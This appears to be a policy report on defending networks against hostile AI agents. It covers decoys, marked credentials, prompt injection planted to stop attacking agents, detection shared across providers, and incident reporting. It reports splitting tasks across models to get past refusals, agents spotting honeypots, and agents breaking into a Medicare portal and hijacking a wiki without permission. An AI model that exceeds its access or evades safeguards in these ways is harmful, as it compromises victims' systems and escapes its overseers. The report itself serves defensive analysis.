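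The two positions are easier to reconcile if Cyber Shield is a long-term goal. Chismon says agentic defence isn't ready to rely on and that making it safe is still an unsolved problem. The NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it, and for now he recommends low-risk uses such as summarising threat reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the system will need AI that can explain its decisions, and agents that communicate with one another but remain under each organisation's control. That control would let a hospital forbid an agent to disconnect its scanners, but the hospital would then be responsible for having staff available at all hours to decide what the agent should do instead.

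## Using decoys and misleading inputs

A honeypot is a decoy, such as a server that does no real work. Legitimate users have no reason to log in to it, so a single login is worth investigating, and defenders avoid most of the false alarms that other detectors raise. Decoys can also waste an agent's time, and because an agent reads much of what it finds, defenders can leave misleading text for it.

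### Choosing a decoy

A decoy meant as an alarm belongs inside the network, where hardly anyone should come across it. It can be as simple as a fake login page that records who tries it. Public decoys are better for studying attackers. A fake login page on the open internet would be useless as an alarm because automated programs constantly try passwords on every server they can find.

Defenders also have to choose how much an intruder can do inside the decoy. A simple decoy imitates a few responses. It takes few resources to run and gives the intruder nothing to take over, but it soon looks fake. A real machine with nothing valuable on it can keep an intruder busy for longer and shows defenders more of what the intruder does. But somebody has to supervise it, or the intruder may use it to attack other people.

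A language model can make a simple decoy more convincing. In *Honeyval* (2026), an otherwise empty server passes every request to a model, which writes a reply based on what the imitated application should do. There is no real application to break into, so the risk is about as low as with a simple decoy. But the defender pays for each reply, and a persistent agent could run up a large bill. The researchers capped spending at $10 a run.

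| Decoy | Best use | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake password in a file | Warning | A few minutes to plant, and someone to answer the alarm | The agent finds a real password first |
| Simple fake service inside the network | Warning | Occasional upkeep | The agent never visits it, or recognises it |
| Fake service run by a model | Delay and study | A fee for every reply | The model's answers contradict one another |
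| Real machine used as a decoy | Delay and study | Constant supervision | The intruder uses it to attack others |
| Decoy on the open internet | Study | Sorting through millions of contacts | Skilled attackers go elsewhere |

Northgate needs only the first two. Studying agents mostly benefits other people, so a haulage firm has little reason to pay for it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund research on honeypots designed for agents. They also want organisations that already run honeypots to start recording agent activity.

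### Marked passwords and keys

A marked credential is a fake password or key that raises an alarm when someone uses it. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that the credential still works this way after it is stolen. If the attacker tries it weeks later, the alarm can reveal the address of the attacker's machine, even if nobody noticed the break-in. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) describes documents that similarly contact the defender when someone opens them.

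*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of an alarm. Suppose an intruder finds *m* real credentials and *k* marked ones, can't tell them apart and picks one at random. The chance of an alarm is the chance of picking a marked one, *k*/(*m* + *k*), multiplied by the chance that the alarm works. With one real password, four marked ones and an alarm that always works, the chance is 80%. Adding five more marked passwords would raise it only to 90%.

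An agent that tries passwords until one works would use, on average, two of the four marked ones before reaching the real one. It would still get in, perhaps seconds later, so the alarm has to trigger a response.

The formula no longer holds if the agent can tell which password is real. *PHANTOM* warns that generic fakes don't follow an organisation's naming habits, and that attackers can tune scanning tools to detect them. A script that logs in to the database every night also reveals which password works.

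Leaving no real password or key for an agent to find is safer than relying on decoys. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set up a mock records service with a page that leaked a real key, and placed decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file with a marked key. In both runs with decoys, a small language model ignored them, took the real key and copied the records in six requests.

A second experiment, with an even smaller model, compared three versions of the service in 20 sessions each. The agent stole the records in every session when a page leaked the real key, and in none when Ghifiardi removed that page. When the page contained a marked key instead, the agent again stole nothing, and the service identified the agent and cut off its access in 19 of the 20 sessions.

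Closing the leak therefore accounted for all the measurable prevention, and the marked key added a way to detect the agent. A real intruder might find the bait less reliably, because the instructions told the agent which pages to look at. Still, the result suggests that once Northgate's IT manager has removed the real database password from the script, it would be useful to leave a marked one in its place.

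### Counting agents on the open internet

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to find out how many public attacks came from language-model agents. They ran decoy servers on ten internet addresses in various countries, gave some of them official-sounding names, and listed the servers on search engines that hackers use.

The servers' login messages, command results and files contained text addressed to language models. A model may follow such text, which an ordinary attack script can't understand. A person might also follow it, so Reworr and Volkov timed the replies. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type. Speed alone could not identify agents, because most attack scripts were just as fast. A visitor that followed the text counted as a potential agent, or as a confirmed one if it also replied quickly.

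In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 contacts and eight potential agents, or about one agent per million contacts. The project's website, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later showed 16,629,593 contacts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 came from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer separate attackers.

These figures are best read as a minimum, because the method misses any agent that ignores the planted text, and skilled attackers may not bother with random, poorly protected servers. The later counts also stop in December 2025, seven months before ARTEX appeared, so they don't show how common agents are now.

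### Delaying an agent and stopping it

*Mirage* (Kouremetis, Alford and Lawrence, 2023) tested decoys against attack software that planned its own steps. It used two attackers, one that stole files and one that encrypted them for ransom, each with three planning methods. One decoy renamed files after the attacker had listed them. Another placed large, random files where the attacker would find them. A third emptied the folder where the attacker was collecting stolen files, so the attacker detected the loss only when it tried to send them.

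Over 72 runs, a quarter of them without decoys, all three decoys made the attackers perform worse. The folder trick also kept the ransomware from spreading to other machines. But each combination was run only three times, and the attackers used conventional planning programs instead of language models. Two of the decoys also depended on software recognising hostile commands, which is harder when an agent can vary them.

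*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for testing attackers and decoys on copies of realistic networks. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as the attacker, stole data in two of ten runs without decoys. It stole nothing in 30 runs with decoys, ten for each of three arrangements, and spent 88% to 92% of its commands on the decoys.

The difference in thefts is weak evidence because the model rarely succeeded anyway. Even if decoys had no effect, both successes would fall among the ten runs without decoys about 6% of the time. The wasted commands are stronger evidence, mainly that decoys delay an agent. If nine-tenths of an agent's commands go to decoys and the rest work as before, a 20-minute theft takes 200 minutes. The delay gives a team on duty time to respond, but it makes little difference if nobody is watching.

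Fixed decoys usually only slowed Perry's scripted attackers down. A mixture of fake machines, passwords and data delayed an imitation of the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit bureau, by 49%. The same defence delayed an attacker that already knew the network's layout by only 2.5%, because that attacker took all the real data before touching a decoy.

The defence had to react to stop attackers. In one version, whenever a machine contacted a decoy, the defence restored both the machine and the decoy to a clean state. Better monitoring also helped. In the Equifax-style network, one scripted attacker reached all its targets without decoys, 86% with fixed decoys, and only 3% when software on each machine could also detect the use of decoys.

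Where the decoys were placed also mattered. In another network, modelled on a fuel pipeline company's, Singer and colleagues gave the informed attacker false information about the layout and concentrated decoys around the industrial controls. This slowed the attacker by a factor of 3.2, though it could still reach less important machines.

An automatic response to a decoy login can be fast. In a separate test by Ghifiardi, after the attacker logged in to a decoy, the system blocked its next attempt to export data within 303 milliseconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single trial with one legitimate client, and a real network would have many more to protect.

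### Tests with stronger attackers

Later tests have used much stronger attackers, mostly against single web applications. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Before each attack, a language model read the application's source code and planned fake pages and keys to suit it. This typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. A conventional program then monitored each visitor. If a visitor used a decoy, or sent an obvious attack to a part of the application that the model had marked as risky, the program redirected all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with no real secrets.

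| Attacker and tasks | Real applications compromised without decoys | With decoys and the isolated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0, with 31 valid runs |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

In about half the ARTEX runs with decoys, the agent's exploit worked on a decoy copy of the application while the real one stayed safe. The decoys diverted the attack without making the agent less capable. They suit organisations that can't patch quickly, because defenders don't need to know which flaw the attacker will use.

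The fall from 26 to 5 is weaker evidence than the ARTEX results, because the researchers had developed the decoys using the same model and tasks that they tested them on. With decoys, ARTEX completed none of the 30 tasks that it had completed without them and that had a valid run, but this is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.6%. The method fails if the first harmful request gets through before the program has identified the attacker. The program may also treat an attacker that changes its address as a new visitor. Each attacker in the test had its own connection, so the program never had to distinguish it from customers sharing an address.

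Roh and colleagues also describe two systems that left the real weakness within reach. AgentTrap, which puts decoys beside the real weakness, reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare, which builds a fake machine during the attack and leaves clues leading to it, had no reported real compromises on 15 tasks. Decoys can therefore work while a real weakness is still reachable, but only as long as the agent pursues the decoys instead.

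People who go after a decoy often miss the real flaw next to it. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human security testers, and found that decoys largely lose this protective effect against AI, which can pursue both the decoy and the flaw. The researchers' employer, Horizon3.ai, sells automated attack testing and may benefit from this finding, but Ghifiardi's first experiment also suggests that a decoy beside an open weakness is a poor substitute for fixing it.

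False evidence can still mislead agents. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks with decoys, including five in which its report correctly identified something else as a decoy. An attacker who relies on such reports has to check them by hand, as GTG-1002's operators did with Claude's exaggerated findings.

Attackers can instruct their agents to watch for decoys, however. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which an agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% of the time when they did not. Decoys left on their default settings are likely to be the easiest to recognise.

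### Text that confuses or halts an agent

A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it reads as text, and can mistake one for the other. Criminals exploit this weakness to hijack companies' agents, a technique called prompt injection. Defenders can use the same technique by planting text that sends a hostile agent down a false trail, traps it in a loop or causes it to stop.

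*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, which plants prompt injections in decoy services and was more than 95% effective in its tests. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, exploited other weaknesses in language models, including their biases, limited memory and way of splitting text into pieces. Both studies tested models much older than today's, so their success rates are a poor guide to how Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro would behave.

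Ee and colleagues had good reasons to call this approach speculative. A defender may have only brief contact with an agent, usually doesn't know which model it uses, and has to keep up as developers make models harder to manipulate.

Brief contact is probably the least serious of these problems, because an agent has to read a server's replies to attack it, and one reply may be enough to mislead the agent. Decoys can also prolong the contact, as they did in Perry.

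Defenders can sometimes use planted traps, like those in *Say Shibboleth*, to identify the model an attacking agent runs on. But setting the traps and reading the results takes time, and the attacker may switch models afterwards.

Agents' growing resistance to planted instructions is harder to overcome, because honest users need it too. Northgate wants its invoice agent to ignore instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice, but training that achieves this may also help a hostile agent ignore Northgate's traps. In *Hunting for AI Hackers*, Reworr replies that a defender who only wants to recognise an agent should have an easier task, because they don't have to make it do anything harmful, though he expects the planted text to need regular updates. False evidence may stay effective longer than planted instructions, because a model that refuses to follow instructions in a file can still treat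 a password in it as real.

Planting text makes the most sense when defenders know which open-weight model an attacker is using. They can download the same model, connect it to the same framework and test thousands of messages without alerting anyone. The model's developer can't update the attacker's copy remotely, so a message that works should keep working until the attacker changes their setup. Attackers using ARTEX often pair it with DeepSeek Flash models, so a security company could test that combination once and share the results with all its customers.

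The attacker can respond by retraining the model, replacing it, or adding a filter that removes suspicious text before it reaches the model. Each takes some effort, so many people who download a free framework may not bother, though a skilled group probably would. Planted text is therefore worth researching as an easy extra defence against common frameworks, but no organisation should rely on it to protect something important.

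### Harmless agents and legal limits

Decoys cause fewer false alarms only if legitimate users leave them alone, and AI agents don't always do so. In one of Ghifiardi's group tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy key it found on the service, and the system cut off its access. In another, a legitimate agent saw the decoy and left it alone. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the first shows that using a decoy key doesn't prove bad intent. Ghifiardi's system blocked clients for only 15 minutes, which limits the harm from a mistake.

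Text meant to stop agents can do more damage, because it may affect any agent that reads it. On a public page, it could stop a customer's shopping assistant or a search engine. Inside Northgate, it could stop the invoice agent, or end up in the logs and mislead the model that sorts security alerts. The IT manager should put it only where no approved agent needs to go, test it on the firm's own agents, and remove it from logs before a model reads them.

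Companies generally have a good deal of legal freedom over what they put in fake files on their own servers. But Mantis also has an active mode, which leads the hostile agent to compromise the attacker's machine. That can amount to breaking into someone else's computer, which private companies usually have no legal right to do, even in self-defence. The attacker may also be using another victim's machine. A counterattack on Hugging Face's intruder, for example, could have hit OpenAI's research systems.

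## Detecting campaigns across providers and organisations

An organisation's logs and decoys cover only its own systems, but an agent can spread a campaign across many organisations. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face had traces of an unknown attacker and OpenAI had records of its own agents misbehaving, but the two companies didn't connect them until 20 July.

Those agents all came from one developer, but attackers can divide the work between several companies' models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a campaign against the Mexican government that combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In another campaign, a DeepSeek model did the reconnaissance and Claude did the harder work of assessing weaknesses and running attack tools. Splitting a job can also get around refusals. In an experiment they cite, Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus produced malicious code 43% of the time when researchers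 divided the task between them, and 3% of the time when the models worked alone. Both models are old, but a provider still has little reason to refuse a request that looks harmless by itself.

### One campaign, six partial views

Suppose an attacker targets Northgate, a supermarket that Northgate delivers to, and a clinic that uses the same login software. The attack framework runs on a machine rented from a cloud host, and it sends questions about software to one model provider and requests for code to another.

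The law on what these six may tell one another varies by country. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was written to protect companies that share technical signs of an attack, provided they first remove unrelated personal information. European privacy law lets organisations use personal data for network security, but only as much as they need. Under either approach, sharing a server's address is much safer than sharing a customer's conversations.

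| Party | What it can see | What it can usually share | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model provider | An account asking about flaws in login software | The address the account connects from, and its methods | Whether the systems' owners approved the work |
| Second model provider | Another account asking for a script that copies a database | That account's address and methods | Whose database the script will run on |
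| Cloud host | A rented machine connecting to three organisations, and who paid for it | The machine's address, but seldom the customer's name without a legal order | A complaint from a victim, with exact times |
| Northgate | Many failed logins, then a large upload | Its own logs, without personal details | Where else the same address has appeared |
| Supermarket | Northgate's usual login at an unusual hour | The time and address of that login | News that Northgate's password is stolen |
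| Clinic | Failed logins | Its logs, without anything about patients | A warning to patch before the attacker returns |

They could uncover much of this campaign without sharing any conversations. If the address of the rented machine appears in all three victims' logs and in both providers' account records, somebody who sees all of these records can connect them. A successful login from that address with a stolen password is much stronger evidence than contact alone, because automated scanners contact almost everyone. If the attacker uses a different machine for each victim, this link disappears and the six would have to compare behaviour, which is slower and more likely to produce mistakes.

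### How AI companies find misuse

The most detailed public account of a provider's monitoring comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. The study left out banned accounts with too little detail to classify. The researchers matched the activity in each account to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

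Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 reflect how much the model could help, and up to 30 reflect actual or possible harm. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim still gets attention. The score ranks how worrying the misuse is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

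Most of these users were still preparing. Of the 832, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and moving between machines was the best marker of high risk among the techniques. Neither a user's technical skill nor the number of techniques they used was a good guide to risk. GTG-1002 scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more. Unlike them, it had a framework that let Claude chain the techniques together.

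A provider should therefore pay most attention when a customer moves from writing tools to working inside a live network. This finding is sensible, although it partly follows from how the score works, which gives more points to users already inside a victim's network because they can do more harm. Anthropic has expanded its detectors to look for such high-risk behaviour, and is still developing ways to recognise an agent carrying out many steps by itself.

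The study's figures on change over time are harder to interpret. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Suppose there were 1,000 malicious accounts in each half, 400 of them medium risk or higher, and Anthropic always caught 40% of the others. If its detection rate for the 400 riskier accounts rose from 30% to 75%, the share would rise from 33% to 56% without any change in the attackers. That would be a very large improvement in six months, so some of the rise probably does reflect a change in the attackers.

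The sample also provides little evidence about people who split their work. Someone who gave Claude one harmless-looking step and sent the rest elsewhere might never have been banned, and would probably have scored low.

Other companies' reports are hard to compare with this one because they cover different subjects. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes accounts that began manipulating the company's models into revealing their hidden reasoning in early July. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covers Russian and Iranian propaganda. Both may help other AI companies recognise coordinated misuse, but network owners will learn little from them about intruding agents.

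Google's threat researchers study intrusions and malware, including PROMPTFLUX, which rewrites its own code. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that a recent Google report scatters techniques through its narrative and identifies the model only as "Gemini", without giving the version.

Microsoft is unusual among AI providers because it also sells security software, which lets it see attackers on victims' machines. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI identified five state-linked hacking groups that were using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed their accounts. At the time, the groups mostly used the models for research, translation and coding help, but the case is still a good example of two companies combining their knowledge of attackers and accounts.

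### When the attacker hosts the model

If the attacker in the example switches to Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented processors, both model providers can no longer see the campaign. Nobody can read the requests or the model's reasoning, and there is no account history that might connect this week's attack with last month's.

The cloud host can still see heavy use of AI processors and connections to other organisations' login pages. Many legitimate customers also run models, so heavy processor use alone is weak evidence of an attack. An attacker who owns the hardware avoids the host as well.

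Some signals remain outside the attacker's control. The traffic must still reach the victims and may touch a decoy on the way. Researchers can scan the internet for badly hidden attack software, and they counted thousands of ARTEX control panels this way. Investigators sometimes get hold of an attacker's copy of a framework, as they did with ARTEX, and can then see which models it uses.

These signals mostly come from victims and investigators, so the spread of open-weight models makes sharing between victims more valuable and sharing between AI companies less so. For now, many attackers may use a closed model for the hardest step, as in the campaign that used both DeepSeek and Claude. They will have less reason to as open-weight models improve.

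### A common format for alerts

Mittelsteadt and colleagues think providers' current reports are too slow and too vague to help defenders. For example, Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 came out about two months after the company noticed the activity, and didn't explain how it had calculated that AI did 80–90% of the work. Some companies also warn unnamed partners early, which leaves everyone else waiting.

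They propose a common standard for public alerts, mainly for AI companies and the cloud companies that run agents. Each alert would state the affected systems, severity and remedies, as security bulletins already do. It would also give the exact model version, the attack framework, the method of getting past safeguards, and how much the agent did by itself. People and security software should be able to read the alerts. Northgate's IT manager won't study them, but the supplier of his monitoring software could load them automatically.

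The standard would give priority to an attacker's techniques and choice of tools, and the least weight to file fingerprints and network addresses, which an agent can change easily. In 2025, according to CrowdStrike, 79% of detected attacks used no malware, so there was often no malicious file to fingerprint. Guru and colleagues could place every observation in the ATT&CK catalogue, but it had no entry for an agent that chooses its own next step. Anthropic is discussing this gap with MITRE, which maintains the catalogue.

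Mittelsteadt and colleagues want timely alerts but don't set a deadline in hours. A reasonable solution would be for the provider to publish the affected products, the tools and any useful addresses within a few hours of confirming an attack, then add the analysis over the following weeks. The addresses are most useful at the start, while the attacker is still using them.

Publishing how an attacker got past safeguards is the weakest part of the proposal. Another attacker could copy the method before every provider has a fix, and an agent could read the alert and change its behaviour. The method should go privately to other AI companies first.

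An industry group could write the first version quickly. Mittelsteadt and colleagues prefer the Agentic AI Foundation, which already looks after several technical standards for agents, to the Frontier Model Forum, which has few members, all of them American. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a safety standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. They could give it this job, but a format that suits three large developers might not suit cloud hosts or smaller AI companies.

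### An exchange for private signals

A public alert comes after somebody has recognised an attack. To find the campaign in the table, the six parties would have to compare weak signals before any of them was sure it was seeing an attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE) for this. AI and cloud companies would send it signals in near real time, and it would look for connections, warn the organisations affected and eventually coordinate action against attackers. National response teams and existing industry groups would share what they know and pass on warnings, so Northgate wouldn't have to join.

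The Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share signals of online fraud, suggests that parts of cross-provider detection could work. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of those shared were new to the organisation that received them. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all take part, so large competitors will evidently share some data. However, these figures don't show how much fraud the exchange prevented, and scam website addresses are much less private than chatbot conversations.

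CRISP, a scheme for American electricity companies, is closer to what an ACE would need. A device on each company's network automatically sends traffic data to a central team, which looks for attacks on the whole sector. CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market. But electricity companies share their own traffic and get protection in return, whereas AI companies would be sharing their customers' activity, mostly to protect other people. AI companies would therefore have less to gain, and more to justify if something went wrong.

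Several related efforts have begun since Mittelsteadt and colleagues published their proposal in May 2026. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that the American government would bring together AI developers and essential services to share information about vulnerabilities. This information helps with patching but doesn't reveal who is attacking. The same month, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI threat fusion center, and *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) called for a real-time monitoring strategy for the European Union.

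In August more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare and Hugging Face, the kind of members an exchange would need. The signatories asked for more funding, tools, model access and practical help for poorly resourced operators of essential services, according to CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense*. The call is useful, but it is a smaller commitment than sending each other live data. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators and findings with partners in government and industry, but neither this nor the call amounts to an ACE.

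### Speed, privacy and false accusations

An exchange is most useful if members share signals quickly, before anyone has had time to check them properly, but this increases the risk of accusing innocent customers. If members checked 100 million accounts and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, they would flag 1,000 innocent customers, probably including many penetration testers, whose work looks like an attack. If every provider closed an account as soon as another flagged it, a tester could lose access to all the leading models because of one company's mistake.

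Members should therefore treat a shared signal as a reason to check their own records, and act only on what they find there. The exchange should record who sent each signal, let it expire, and give people a way to challenge it. These checks take time, but a provider can review one account's recent activity in minutes and limit risky requests during the review.

It can also be hard to tell who is behind an agent. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts. A group of suspicious accounts may therefore belong to many attackers or to one person running a script. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest research into recognising attackers by how they write their prompts, but warn that the same technique could identify ordinary users who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

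A badly configured database at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access tokens. An exchange that held chat logs from many AI companies would be a far more attractive target, and a thief could also learn what defenders can detect. The best protection is not to collect the logs. Members could instead compare scrambled versions of addresses and payment details, and exchange more only when they find a match. More advanced methods let organisations analyse their combined data without showing it to one another, though these can be slow. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want research into the smallest set of signals that would still reveal a campaign. That research should come before anyone installs sensors at AI companies.

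Companies also worry about lawsuits. Sharing data with competitors can raise antitrust questions, and sending it abroad can break rules on where personal data must stay. In May the future of the 2015 American law was uncertain, and lawyers may well advise companies to share nothing until that is settled. Clear legal protection for sharing a short list of technical signals would therefore probably increase sharing more than a new institution without that protection.

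### Reporting duties and the Medicare breach

Governments can also require companies to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit, starting on 1 January 2027.

Both deadlines are long compared with the time an agent needs to break in. An attacker who took three hours per break-in, which is slower than some ARTEX users, could complete 24 in a row in 72 hours, and 120 in 15 days. The reports also go to state officials, who then have to decide whether to warn anyone. These laws can help governments learn from incidents and hold developers to account, but they won't stop an attack in progress.

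The breach of an Australian Medicare website shows where delays can occur. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from emails and messages released in parliament.

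| Step | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has documented the breach internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The team confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials know | 19 September | 92 |

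The Australian prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. That limited the harm, but for nearly three months the agency didn't know about a hole in a public website that anyone else could have found.

If California's reporting period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. New York's deadline would have been 15 August. But California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so this breach probably wouldn't have counted. Neither law would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, and neither reporting period would have started during the 54 days before OpenAI had documented the breach.

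Another incident was also disclosed late. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

A better rule would require a developer to tell the victim directly within a day of finding good evidence of a break-in, even if nobody is hurt. It would also require the developer to promptly check the runs of any agent that can reach the internet, since the longest delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI had written anything down. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. That is too many to check by hand, but software could flag runs in which an agent got into a system without permission.

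The victim has to be reachable too. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the security team opened it almost 36 hours later. An agent could have completed several break-ins in that time. Any organisation that runs important systems should publish a contact that reaches someone on duty at night, and AI companies should telephone if nobody answers the email.

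## Cutting off accounts, computing power, money and networks

The attacker in the Northgate example depends on two AI accounts, a rented machine, a way to pay for them, and a network connection to the three victims. Other people provide all of these and can take them away. A company can usually close a customer's account on reasonable suspicion because the contract allows it, whereas police generally need a judge's approval to change something on a stranger's computer.

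| Measure | Who decides, and on what evidence | Time to take effect | Who else it hurts | How attackers recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a model account or cancelling a key | The provider, on signs of misuse | Minutes | Customers under false suspicion, or the owner of a stolen key | Another account or an open-weight model |
| Acting against a reseller of model access | The provider, or a court that accepts its evidence | Minutes for keys, weeks for a court case | Buyers who thought the reseller was honest | Another reseller |
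| Suspending rented machines | The cloud company, often after a complaint with addresses and times | Minutes to days | The owner of a hijacked account | Another host |
| Freezing money | A bank or exchange on suspicion, or a court | Hours to weeks | People whose money passed through the same account | New accounts, stolen cards |
| Seizing domains or blocking traffic | A court, or a network operator on its own network | Hours to weeks | Honest sites that share the domain or address | New domains and servers |
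| Removing malicious software | Police with a warrant | Weeks to prepare | Owners whose machines malfunction | Breaking in again through the same flaw |
| Switching off a data centre | Its operator, or a government with emergency powers, on strong evidence that the agent is there | Minutes after the decision | Every other customer there | Copies elsewhere |
| Cutting off a region or the whole internet | Governments, in an extreme emergency | Minutes to days | Almost everyone | Private links, satellites, stored addresses |

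### Accounts and resold access

Closing an account is quick, but it warns the attacker. If an attacker uses two model providers, and one closes its account on Monday and the other on Thursday, the attacker has three days to move the work elsewhere. The providers and the cloud host would do better to save their records, agree on a time and close all the accounts at once, unless a victim is losing data while they wait.

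Changing a stolen password inside a victim's network may not be enough, because many services leave existing sessions open. Northgate's IT manager should also end every session on the account and cancel any keys the account has created.

Providers can take resellers to court. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it accused of stealing customers' keys to its AI service and selling access, along with tools for getting round the safeguards. A US court let Microsoft seize a website central to the business, and two months later the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The buyers mostly wanted to make abusive images, but the same trade can supply hackers. The case didn't end the trade, and attackers were still using illegal resellers in the autumn of 2026.

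Governments can also order a provider to cut people off, but this can be much less precise. Csernatoni and Pawlak attribute last summer's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to a US export-control directive. It required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models, which in effect disabled the models for everyone.

### Rented computers and customer checks

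A cloud company can slow a suspicious machine or block its outgoing connections while staff investigate, then suspend it if the investigation supports their suspicion. It should copy the machine's disk and memory before wiping anything, since the copy might contain the attack framework, a list of targets and Northgate's customer records.

Customer checks could make it harder to rent another machine. Even large cloud companies mainly check that a customer can pay. They verify a card or bank account, and ask businesses for registration details such as a tax number. A criminal with a stolen card and a plausible name may well pass. Thorough identity checks would stop more criminals, but they wouldn't show what a customer intends to do with the machine.

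In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed stricter checks on cloud customers. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records that could help law enforcement, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The department does not seem to have issued a final version. The proposal also had a gap, because an attacker could claim to be American and a provider can't reliably tell who is foreign without checking everyone.

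A different American rule on cloud computing took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires an export licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies are based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or have a parent company there. Data centres that already serve them above that amount have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

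The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as closing a loophole in chip export restrictions, and the rule would do little against hackers. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American chip controls, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors or 330 of its newer B200s. The first highly autonomous agents might need only tens to hundreds of such processors and could stay below the threshold. Computing power that an attacker uses through an American company's hijacked account wouldn't count towards it at all. The rule may still help investigators a little, because data centres will have to find out who owns their larger customers.

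### Money

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to "deny financial exit" to cybercriminals, which mostly means stopping them from turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Banks, and cryptocurrency exchanges in most large markets, must already verify customers' names and addresses and report suspicious payments. They can often freeze an account within hours, but thieves can move cryptocurrency through hundreds of accounts in that time.

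The share of stolen or extorted cryptocurrency that can be seized or frozen varies widely. In May 2021 the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoins. A month later the FBI recovered 63.7 of them because it had obtained the key to the account that held them. After thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, other companies froze about $43 million, or 3%, within a day or so.

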